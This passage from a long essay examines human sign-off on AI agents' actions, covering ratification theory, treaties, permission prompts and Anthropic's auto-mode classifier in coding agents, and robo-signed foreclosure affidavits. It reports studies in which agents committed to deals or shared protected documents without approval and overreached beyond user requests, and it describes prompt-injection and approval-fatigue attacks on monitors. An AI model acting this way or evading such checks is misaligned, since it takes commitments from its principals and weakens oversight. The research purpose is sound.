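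Putnam suggests that private information causes trouble partly because each negotiator knows more about politics at home than the other side does, and so can exaggerate how few deals would be ratified. But a partner who doubts that a deal will be ratified values it less and asks for more in return. Ideally, a negotiator would convince the other side that this exact deal will certainly be ratified and that one slightly worse for the negotiator's own side won't, but this is hard to do. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about politics in the other countries.

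Many models also assume that the ratifier compares each deal only with having no deal. If every likely deal is better than nothing, this ratifier approves all of them and gives the negotiator no extra bargaining power. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys instead lets the ratifier reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, after which bargaining resumes. The need for approval then helps the negotiator even when everyone would be worse off without a deal, except in extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and what they are dividing is hard to split. An approver who checks only whether an AI agent's deal is better than no deal therefore adds little bargaining power, and agents that must settle in seconds may be close to the exceptional case.

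In Sethi and Yoo's (2024) model in *Group bargaining*, a group also gets a larger total share when it needs a larger majority to ratify. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* gives the example of a treaty with Mexico that needed the votes of at least 64 of 96 US senators, which limited Mexico's ability to play the states off against each other. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the way its institutions constrain its negotiators. This fits Schelling's argument, but real trade talks differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of one institution.

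Laboratory experiments can isolate it better. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Germany bargain in pairs over 12 euros. One student proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2.

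By the last of 16 rounds, responders who could bind themselves earned about 2.30 euros more than responders who could not. But they typically committed to about half the money, not 10 euros. When both players could bind themselves at the same time, nearly all of them eventually chose an equal split and so avoided a stalemate. These students knew exactly how much there was to divide, and nobody needed a third person's approval. An earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, is closer to the case of AI agents. In that experiment, sending a delegate helped whichever side did so, provided the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

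### Treaties between signature and ratification

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. Negotiators normally sign first, but signing does not oblige their state to ratify. The parties can also agree that signature alone will bind them, as they often do for routine matters.

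Between signing a treaty and ratifying it, a country must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. For example, a country that has signed a treaty to hand over a port may not demolish the port while its parliament debates ratification. Companies could give AI agents a similar rule. After two agents agree on terms, the seller would hold the goods and the buyer would keep the money available until a person decides whether to approve the deal.

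The Panama Canal treaties show how the need for approval can improve a negotiator's terms and then reopen them. During the talks, according to Putnam, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. President Jimmy Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger ratification. In September 1977 the two leaders signed one treaty that would give Panama the canal at the end of 1999 and another that guaranteed the canal's neutrality. Panamanian voters approved both in October.

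The Senate then changed the terms. In March 1978 it approved the neutrality treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary, after adding a condition that allowed the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. The condition infuriated Panamanians, and when the Senate approved the other treaty in April, it added a statement that the United States would have no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Torrijos accepted the changes without holding another vote.

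In Putnam's model, ratifiers can only accept or reject a deal, and any change counts as a rejection unless the other side agrees to it. The Senate's conditions show why this limit matters. If approvers can edit a deal, the other side has to bargain twice and will learn to save some concessions for the second round. Congress had earlier recognised a similar problem in trade policy. After refusing to carry out part of one trade agreement, it promised in a 1974 law to vote yes or no on future ones, without amendments, to give foreign governments more confidence in American negotiators. A company could likewise restrict its approvers to yes or no.

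President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, and ratification needed 67. Putnam would call this involuntary defection, which means failing to keep a promise because the people at home won't ratify it. The treaty cannot enter into force without US ratification, so the vote also affected the countries that had already ratified. Clinton said that the United States would continue its policy of not testing, but he could promise this only for his own presidency.

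### Accepting a deal

Human sign-off on a deal that an AI agent wants to accept can work as ratification does for Putnam's negotiators. A's agent can say that its approver will refuse any share below 50, but this helps only if the approver really would refuse. If the approver signs everything, A's side will accept any deal the agent would, and once B discovers this, the midpoint falls from 60 back to 50. Rubber-stamping therefore weakens a company's bargaining position as well as its protection against bad deals.

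B must also have no better alternative. If a competitor's agent will accept a share of 45 immediately, A loses the business by having a tough approver. This is why the same rule can hurt the freight brokers but help a union.

Waiting for approval may reduce the value of a deal even when there is no competitor. The goods might spoil, for example, leaving less than the original 100 to divide. If A's side insists on 50 and B's on 30, the midpoint gives A 60 when nothing is lost and 55 when the total falls to 90. If the total falls to 80, A gets 50, no more than it could have expected by signing at once without a ratifier. Below 80 there is no deal. In this example, A gains from having a ratifier as long as the delay destroys less than a fifth of the value.

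Whether an agent should reveal its principal's limit depends on what the limit represents. Schelling's buyer wants the seller to know about the $16,000 limit because it is well below the $20,000 the house is worth to him. If the agent reveals the $20,000 instead, the seller will ask for all of it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested AI agents in simulated negotiations where the principal had set a threshold for accepting without asking and a worst acceptable price. Across 17 models with publicly available weights, agents revealed the worst acceptable price in between 2 and 80 per cent of negotiations. The simulated opponent then offered that price and would not move. In a separate check with a simple rule-based agent, one sentence revealing the limit reduced the agent's share of the available gains from 70 per cent to nothing.

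Liu's opponent exploits such mistakes more aggressively than current AI negotiators tend to, so the losses are a worst case. They still show that human sign-off can come too late, because by the time a person sees the proposed deal, the agent may already have revealed information it needed to withhold to get a better one.

### Yielding to a threat

Suppose that criminals contact the agent that runs a company's computers and threaten to publish customer records unless it pays within ten minutes. If the agent needs approval to pay and nobody can give it that quickly, the threat cannot succeed, and criminals who know this have less reason to make it. Similarly, a robber gains little by threatening somebody who cannot open the safe. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, and Schelling notes that time locks on bank vaults serve much the same purpose.

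Restricting what negotiators may discuss can offer similar protection. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to win concessions by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives have no authority to discuss other goods, the first country has to postpone its threat. A company could similarly let its purchasing agent discuss price and delivery but not, say, a supplier's threat to leak confidential documents.

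The protection is weaker if the criminals can reach the approver. They may set a deadline of two days instead of ten minutes, or telephone the finance director directly. The sign-off rule then only moves the negotiation to another person, who may be calmer than the agent or may be frightened and alone. A firm policy of refusing, known in advance, would help more than the delay.

Even a small chance of payment can make a cheap threat profitable. If a threat costs the criminals 2 to make and they demand 100, they profit on average whenever the chance of payment is above 2 per cent, ignoring the risk of arrest and any cost of carrying out the threat. Requiring sign-off will do more to deter threats that are expensive to make or that require the criminals to study their victim first.

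### Making a threat

A company might also want its own agent to make threats, for example to cut off a supplier automatically if it misses another delivery. The company could require sign-off before the agent commits to the threat or before it carries it out, and these would have quite different effects.

Requiring a person's approval before the agent commits itself delays the threat, and the supplier may act in the meantime. Schelling observes that the best defence against a threat is often to do what it would forbid before the other side makes the threat. Once a person has approved the commitment, though, it can be as credible as one the agent made alone.

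Requiring approval before punishment makes the threat less believable. After the supplier has missed the delivery, cutting it off may hurt both companies, so the approver will have a good reason to relent, and the supplier can anticipate this. Schelling therefore advises anyone who wants to make a believable threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out. Nuclear threats are the extreme case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the same reasoning motivates full delegation to an AI agent.

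Sign-off slows threats and makes some of them less credible, which may be good for others but puts the party making the threat at a disadvantage. It would weaken extortion, though it would also weaken threats that deter aggression. An intermediate option is to break a large punishment into small steps, which Schelling recommends for other reasons. The company could reduce its orders by 5 per cent after each late delivery, with a person approving every reduction. Each step would do the company little enough harm that it could carry it out, so the supplier would have more reason to believe the threat.

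### A rival that has already bound itself

None of these advantages helps once a rival has made an irrevocable commitment. Suppose B's agent has committed to demanding 70 of the 100, and nobody on B's side can change that. If A's approver insists on 50, A gets nothing. The best the approver can do is reconsider and accept 30, which A's agent could have accepted without asking.

In a commitment race, the need for approval must also be known early if it is to deter threats. An inability to pay deters criminals only if they learn of it before they commit themselves. As Schelling puts it, being out of town does no good when the messenger arrives "with the committed threat". If an automatic system will publish the records in ten minutes unless someone pays, and no explanation can stop it, the approval delay guarantees publication. Refusing to pay may still discourage future criminals, but it cannot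 prevent the present harm.

### Proving that approval is required

Car dealers often say they have to ask their manager, and buyers have learned to doubt them. An AI agent could likewise claim to need approval from someone who does not exist. A US negotiator's claim to need Senate approval is more convincing because the requirement is in a public constitution and the Senate has publicly rejected treaties. Other governments still have to guess how the Senate will vote.

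Treaty law gives states a practical reason to disclose limits on their negotiators' authority. Under the Vienna Convention, a state whose representative exceeds such a limit normally cannot use this to escape the treaty unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. A company that keeps its approval rule private could face a similar problem, because courts sometimes enforce deals made by an agent who reasonably appeared to have authority.

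Telling an AI agent to ask for approval first does not reliably make it do so. The models in Liu's test made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations. Liu then added code to check one model's binding actions, which prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements. The other side could also treat agreements as binding only once a named person has digitally signed them.

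*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a more general method. Before an agent can run an operation, it has to supply a computer-checkable proof that the operation respects the agreed constraints. One constraint could be that no payment leaves without a valid approval. The other side would not need to trust or inspect the agent. But the proof covers only the system the parties have described. It cannot show that a person read the contract before signing, or that the company hasn't given the signing key to another program.

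A company can show that a deal has approval by producing one signature, but showing criminals that nobody can authorise a quick payment is harder, because the company has to rule out every employee and every other account. A party that wants its threat believed faces the same difficulty, since it must show that nobody has a hidden way to call the threat off. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how countries might prove to each other that their AI systems have certain properties, and finds that several technical problems remain unsolved. Criminals who send thousands of automated threats may not look for proof at all, because checking each victim could cost more than making the threat.

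## Permission prompts in coding agents

Even an approval that a company can prove may have been careless. The best evidence on how carefully people approve AI agents' actions comes from programming. Coding agents run commands on the programmer's computer to write and change software. A bad command can delete a company's data or send its passwords to a stranger, so the agents' makers built them to ask for permission first.

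Permission prompts in coding agents are a small-scale form of human approval. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent reads the relevant files without asking, then proposes a command, often shown as a single line of text, and waits for a response. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and turn off future prompts for similar commands.

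Programmers may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and the software can record every answer. Researchers can also swap an ordinary request for a dangerous one and count how many people refuse it. Company directors would be much harder to study this way because they approve only a few large contracts a year and may not learn for years which ones were mistakes.

### One dangerous command per session

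Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

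The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
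|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added only 6 catches to the classifier's 937.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation for the decline, but it can't explain why testers missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers got that far, since those who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

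### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a reason to want this result. It published the study in its announcement that the classifier would replace prompts as the default, a change that lets its agents work longer without stopping. The testers also had less to lose than working programmers because the command did not threaten their own projects, and people doing a paid study may assume that the organisers have made everything safe.

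In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of another result in the article, that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. He doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to download a helpful-looking package that steals data.

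The closest independent evidence on human reviewers comes from two studies with different designs. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players' miss rate rose towards the end of the game, regardless of how many commands they got through. This suggests that the decline in Anthropic's study was not only due to who clicked fastest, although the game's players were also running out of time, which may explain some of the rise.

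In the other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

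People caught roughly 60 to 67 per cent of the bad requests in these two studies but only 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's, most likely because participants in the two studies expected trouble. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, as were more than a third of the requests in Yan's simulated day, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. The game's players missed only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, so people can evidently recognise such commands when they are looking for them.

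Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect, because dangerous commands are also rare in real work. The exact figure of 13.6 per cent depends on the testers and commands used, and a programmer guarding a live customer database would probably do better. But the improvement would have to be very large for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

### Commands and contracts

A reviewer may also miss a dangerous command because its text does not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the reviewer sees the same prompt whether the command will remove leftover files or the source code and its whole history.

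Showing people the missing information does not always help. Players of the scalex.dev game most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script's contents appeared in a log just above the prompt, but 64.7 per cent of the players still approved the command.

People should be able to review contracts better than commands, because a contract states its terms in words and the person who signs it usually knows the business and may have to answer for the result. But contracts are longer, and a manager who approves 200 similar purchase orders a day or an employee who signs legal documents in bulk has much the same job as Anthropic's testers.

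A contract also has a counterparty, who may benefit if the reviewer is tired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to feed reviewers harmless-looking summaries. A negotiating agent could quite easily cause such fatigue by sending 60 trivial amendments before an expensive one.

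### What programmers do in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This does not necessarily mean that they review prompts carelessly. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. An approval rate is a poor measure of review quality without an estimate of how many requests deserved refusal.

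A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions an agent can use to control a computer. Many users have also written rules that let any Python program run without approval, and a Python program can do almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and prompts that gave the user too little information played a part in 31. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report sessions without incidents.

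Laziness and ignorance do not seem to fully explain why developers approve agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), and the difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more than others did for six of the seven types of action.

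These findings are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent all developers. Still, they cast doubt on whether warnings about the risks would help much. Inspecting the exact changes an agent had made was one of the few habits associated with more careful approval. Wu and Wermke's team suggest that it gives developers something concrete to check.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Serious harm meant harm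 at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they could differ even if the two methods were equally safe. Suppose each method is used in 10,000 sessions, six of which do serious harm. If monitoring flags 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, then 6 per cent of the flagged manual sessions are harmful, compared with 2.4 per cent of the other flagged sessions.

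Users also choose whether to review actions themselves, and Anthropic had advised them to keep doing so on high-stakes infrastructure. The manual sessions may therefore have involved more live databases. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. Plans come up less often, describe the work in ordinary language, and involve choices that users have opinions about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that plan approvals are among the most informative prompts, while most prompts in commercial products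 show only a raw command.

Many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so this doesn't prove that people catch more danger when they review plans. An agent can also depart from its plan, or carry out a sensible step in a harmful way. Similarly, someone who approved a negotiation strategy would still need to compare the final terms with it before signing.

A user who refuses an agent's action may be rejecting only that action or ruling out the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools distinguish between the two. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command could reasonably try another. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may have been tired or short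 of time. Software that learned from such approvals would permanently allow actions the user had approved without paying enough attention.

### An AI as the approver

Anthropic calls its replacement for permission prompts auto mode. Actions that only read information run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can usually undo. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the classifier evaluates the action again with longer reasoning and makes the final decision.

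The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

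An earlier version of the classifier made more mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly have been between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in the spring on requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of the unsafe actions.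 They stress that this rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, which came from ordinary work.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, which compiled the evidence on AI companies' handoffs to their agents, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. It missed 12 per cent of them before the improvements and 7 per cent after. The 89 per cent result in the August experiment is also encouraging, but those commands were clearly dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about cases that depend on what the user meant.

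Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the built-in starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, which extends it to many people who are not programmers.

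### When a person should still look

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. People missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands in an experiment, but they were working through a stream of routine prompts. Someone who knows that the next command will alter a live payment system has a good reason to stop and read it.

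A classifier could help by choosing which commands people review. If 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, a classifier that catches 89 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the rest would block 89 dangerous commands and about 400 safe ones. The two rates come from different versions, so this is only a rough illustration. A person who reviewed only the blocked commands would have much more reason to pay attention, because nearly one in five of the roughly 490 would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand.

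In one group in Yan's experiment, an AI model decided which of the assistant's actions to refer to the participants. It referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, but the participants approved 46 per cent of those seven. Some of these approvals were harmless, as when most people let the assistant telephone the airport about their flight. But 41 per cent also let it read their recent bank transactions.

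A third group in the experiment wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach the assistant asked them about. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had.

### Does an AI approver keep the purpose of sign-off?

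One purpose of human approval is to stop harmful actions, and the classifier seems clearly better at this than a programmer clicking through prompts. It also causes much less delay, so a firm with faster rivals would find it easier to keep than the human reviewer. The freight brokers would have little reason to wait for a reviewer with a 13.6 per cent catch rate.

Another purpose is to let the principal decide what to be bound by, and the classifier is a poor substitute for that. It can check for evidence that the user has consented, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "sort out the office space", and the classifier treats this as covering a five-year lease. Even if the lease is a good one, the manager may know that the company is about to be sold, or may have changed their mind since sending the message. The classifier's most common mistake in March,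 reading too much into what a user had said, is therefore particularly worrying for commitments.

Replacing many reviewers with one model also makes mistakes more correlated. Inattentive programmers will overlook different things, but a trick that gets past one copy of a classifier will probably get past the others. An agent and a classifier from the same developer may also miss the same problems. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which limits one version of this problem but doesn't help if both would misjudge the same facts.

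Wu, Chen and colleagues propose that the approver judge a command by its effects instead of its text. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, gives an AI approver a short report of the effects, and undoes everything if the approver refuses. They tested it on tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of these tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35 per cent with each of six existing systems.

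Wu and colleagues had to block outgoing network connections during these trial runs, because nothing can undo an effect once it has left the computer. Accepting a contract is such an effect. An approver could test the paperwork, such as by checking that an order form produces the right total, but could not try out the acceptance and then take it back.

Anthropic reserves some decisions for people. The classifier is designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

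### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Even a careful approver may get worse over the years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, a person needs to pay attention, understand what the agent is doing and know the subject well. People maintain these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does. A programmer who has mostly approved code for two years may no longer notice a flaw that an active programmer would see at once. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of their work.

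Mitchell and colleagues add that this could in turn affect how the AI is trained. Developers train models partly on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired person's quick approval counts as a success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that attract more quick approvals. Reviewers would then get even less practice at finding problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it in a particular product.

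Loss of skill differs from approval fatigue, which may pass after a night's sleep. Anthropic's experiment shows a decline within one session, so it provides no evidence about lasting damage. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into older kinds of automation, users' self-reports, and early studies of people using chatbots, including one that measured brain connectivity during essay writing. This evidence makes a long-term effect plausible, but nobody knows how large it is for people who approve agents' actions.

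The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent. That works better for code they can restore than for commitments they can't revoke.

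Reviewers can't easily tell when their own attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects that the standard checks didn't catch, while remaining highly confident.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want both developers and employers to support reviewers, and they group their remedies under six headings. "Strategic friction" means making reviewers think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. "Decision design" means saving their attention for questions that need it, partly by presenting related actions together. "Behavioural monitoring" means checking for signs of rubber-stamping, such as reviews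 that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The other headings cover training, which includes regularly doing the work without AI; workload, with enforced breaks and rotation; and the reviewer's role, so that nobody approves work they personally benefit from or has to meet a volume target.

Monitoring also includes planting known errors, as Pistillo and colleagues proposed for AI companies. This looks especially promising because it still works when reviewers overestimate their attention. It might also help reviewers catch more errors, because people who expect a bad request have a reason to look for one, as the players of the approval game did. A company could put a fake contract with an absurd penalty clause in a manager's queue once a week, as long as nobody could send it to a real supplier.

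The remedies have drawbacks, several of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better. Users also tend to dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but they have not tested their remedies on people who approve agents' actions, and most of the remedies would take more of reviewers' time.

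## Documents signed without being read: foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials

Some employers do not want to pay for the time that careful approval takes. In two American cases, the law or a contract required a person to judge each document, but the organisation allowed only seconds for each one. Even an alert reviewer could not judge a document in that time, so rest breaks would not have helped.

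### What the foreclosure signers swore

When a homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the lender can foreclose, which means taking the house and selling it. In 23 US states and jurisdictions, the lender normally has to go to court first. Judges there often decide from the documents alone, without a trial. The main document is an affidavit, a statement that one of the lender's employees swears to before a notary. The employee typically swore that they had reviewed the borrower's account and personally knew how much the borrower owed.

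Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who defended homeowners for free, told Congress in his written testimony, *Foreclosed Justice*, that fewer than 6 per cent of the homeowners in Maine who needed legal help could get it. As a result, in most cases nobody challenged the affidavit and the judge saw no other evidence, which is why so much depended on this oath (Cox, 2010).

One of the people he questioned was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at the lender GMAC Mortgage. In the *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan estimated that he received 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month to sign, or about 400 a day. He had earlier put the figure at 10,000 a month. He checked the sums owed against a computer screen, but he did not read every paragraph, inspect the attachments or appear before the notary. He also testified that a foreclosure affidavit took him five to ten minutes, which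 would allow at most 96 in an eight-hour day. Signing 400 documents in that time would leave an average of 72 seconds for each, although some were deeds and other papers that may have been quicker.

The practice, which journalists called "robo-signing", was not limited to GMAC. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, reports that several employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day. Most checked only that their own names were spelled correctly. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

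### How it came out

Cox questioned Stephan in June 2010 and sent the transcript to lawyers in other states. GMAC asked the court to stop Cox from sharing it and to make him pay a penalty, but the court refused and penalised GMAC instead. In September GMAC announced that it was halting evictions and sales of the affected homes, and two other large banks suspended some of their foreclosure work that autumn.

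A Florida judge had already caught GMAC doing the same thing in 2006. The judge found that it had submitted false testimony and ordered it to prove that it had changed its practices. This penalty in a single state was evidently too small to change how a national company worked. GMAC's legal staff issued a new policy, but Cox says the company ignored it. The employee who had given the false testimony later became Stephan's supervisor.

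### A trial of reading the documents

At Wells Fargo, signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008 the managers responded by cutting the time allowed for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. An email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, which left less than 18 seconds for each.

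One middle manager and her staff then planned to read and verify every affidavit for two weeks, to show how many people the job needed. After a few days the backlog was so large that senior management noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading.

The staff read the documents when their manager let them, but the company stopped them because reading was slow. Approval fatigue therefore can't explain why they signed documents without reading them.

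Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, but the companies had a financial reason to hurry. According to Cox, mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures for the owners of loans, earned most when they foreclosed quickly with few staff. They paid their lawyers a flat fee per case and gave bonuses to the fastest. One Bank of America notary told investigators that the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and evaluated him on it. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* describes reviews that rated the bank's staff partly on volume.

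### Were the affidavits wrong?

GMAC apologised for what it called a procedural error. In a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, it maintained that the affidavits were factually accurate. If so, the homeowners had defaulted, and a careful signer would have signed the same papers.

The evidence against this defence is patchy but fairly strong. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) examined 36 affidavits from JPMorgan Chase. The bank could produce records supporting the debt for only four, and three of those four were inaccurate. The sample is tiny, and the records were missing partly because the bank's software had overwritten account histories. Cox cites a newspaper report that GMAC had foreclosed three times on an Ohio mortgage that was not in default. Nobody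 knows how many such cases there were, and a company that does not read its affidavits has little basis for saying they are accurate.

### The settlement

In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* divides this into $20 billion of relief for borrowers, such as smaller debts and cheaper loans, and $5 billion in cash. About $1.5 billion of the cash was for people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. The $25 billion was not for robo-signing alone, because the settlement also covered other abuses, including lost paperwork.

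The companies had to base affidavits on the signer's own review of reliable evidence, train the signers, and keep records of every notarisation. They could no longer pay staff or outside firms in ways that encouraged them to rush. An independent monitor published regular reports, and a violation could cost up to $1 million, or $5 million for certain repeat violations.

These penalties apply to a breach of the rules even if the affidavit is correct, so a smaller penalty can be enough to make reading worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading an affidavit properly costs $20 and catches every error, that 5 per cent of affidavits contain an error, and that homeowners expose 6 per cent of those errors. Reading then saves the company money only if each exposed error costs it more than about $6,700. If an auditor instead checks 6 per cent of all affidavits and fines the company for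 each one that nobody read, a fine of about $333 is enough.

### Cigna's doctors

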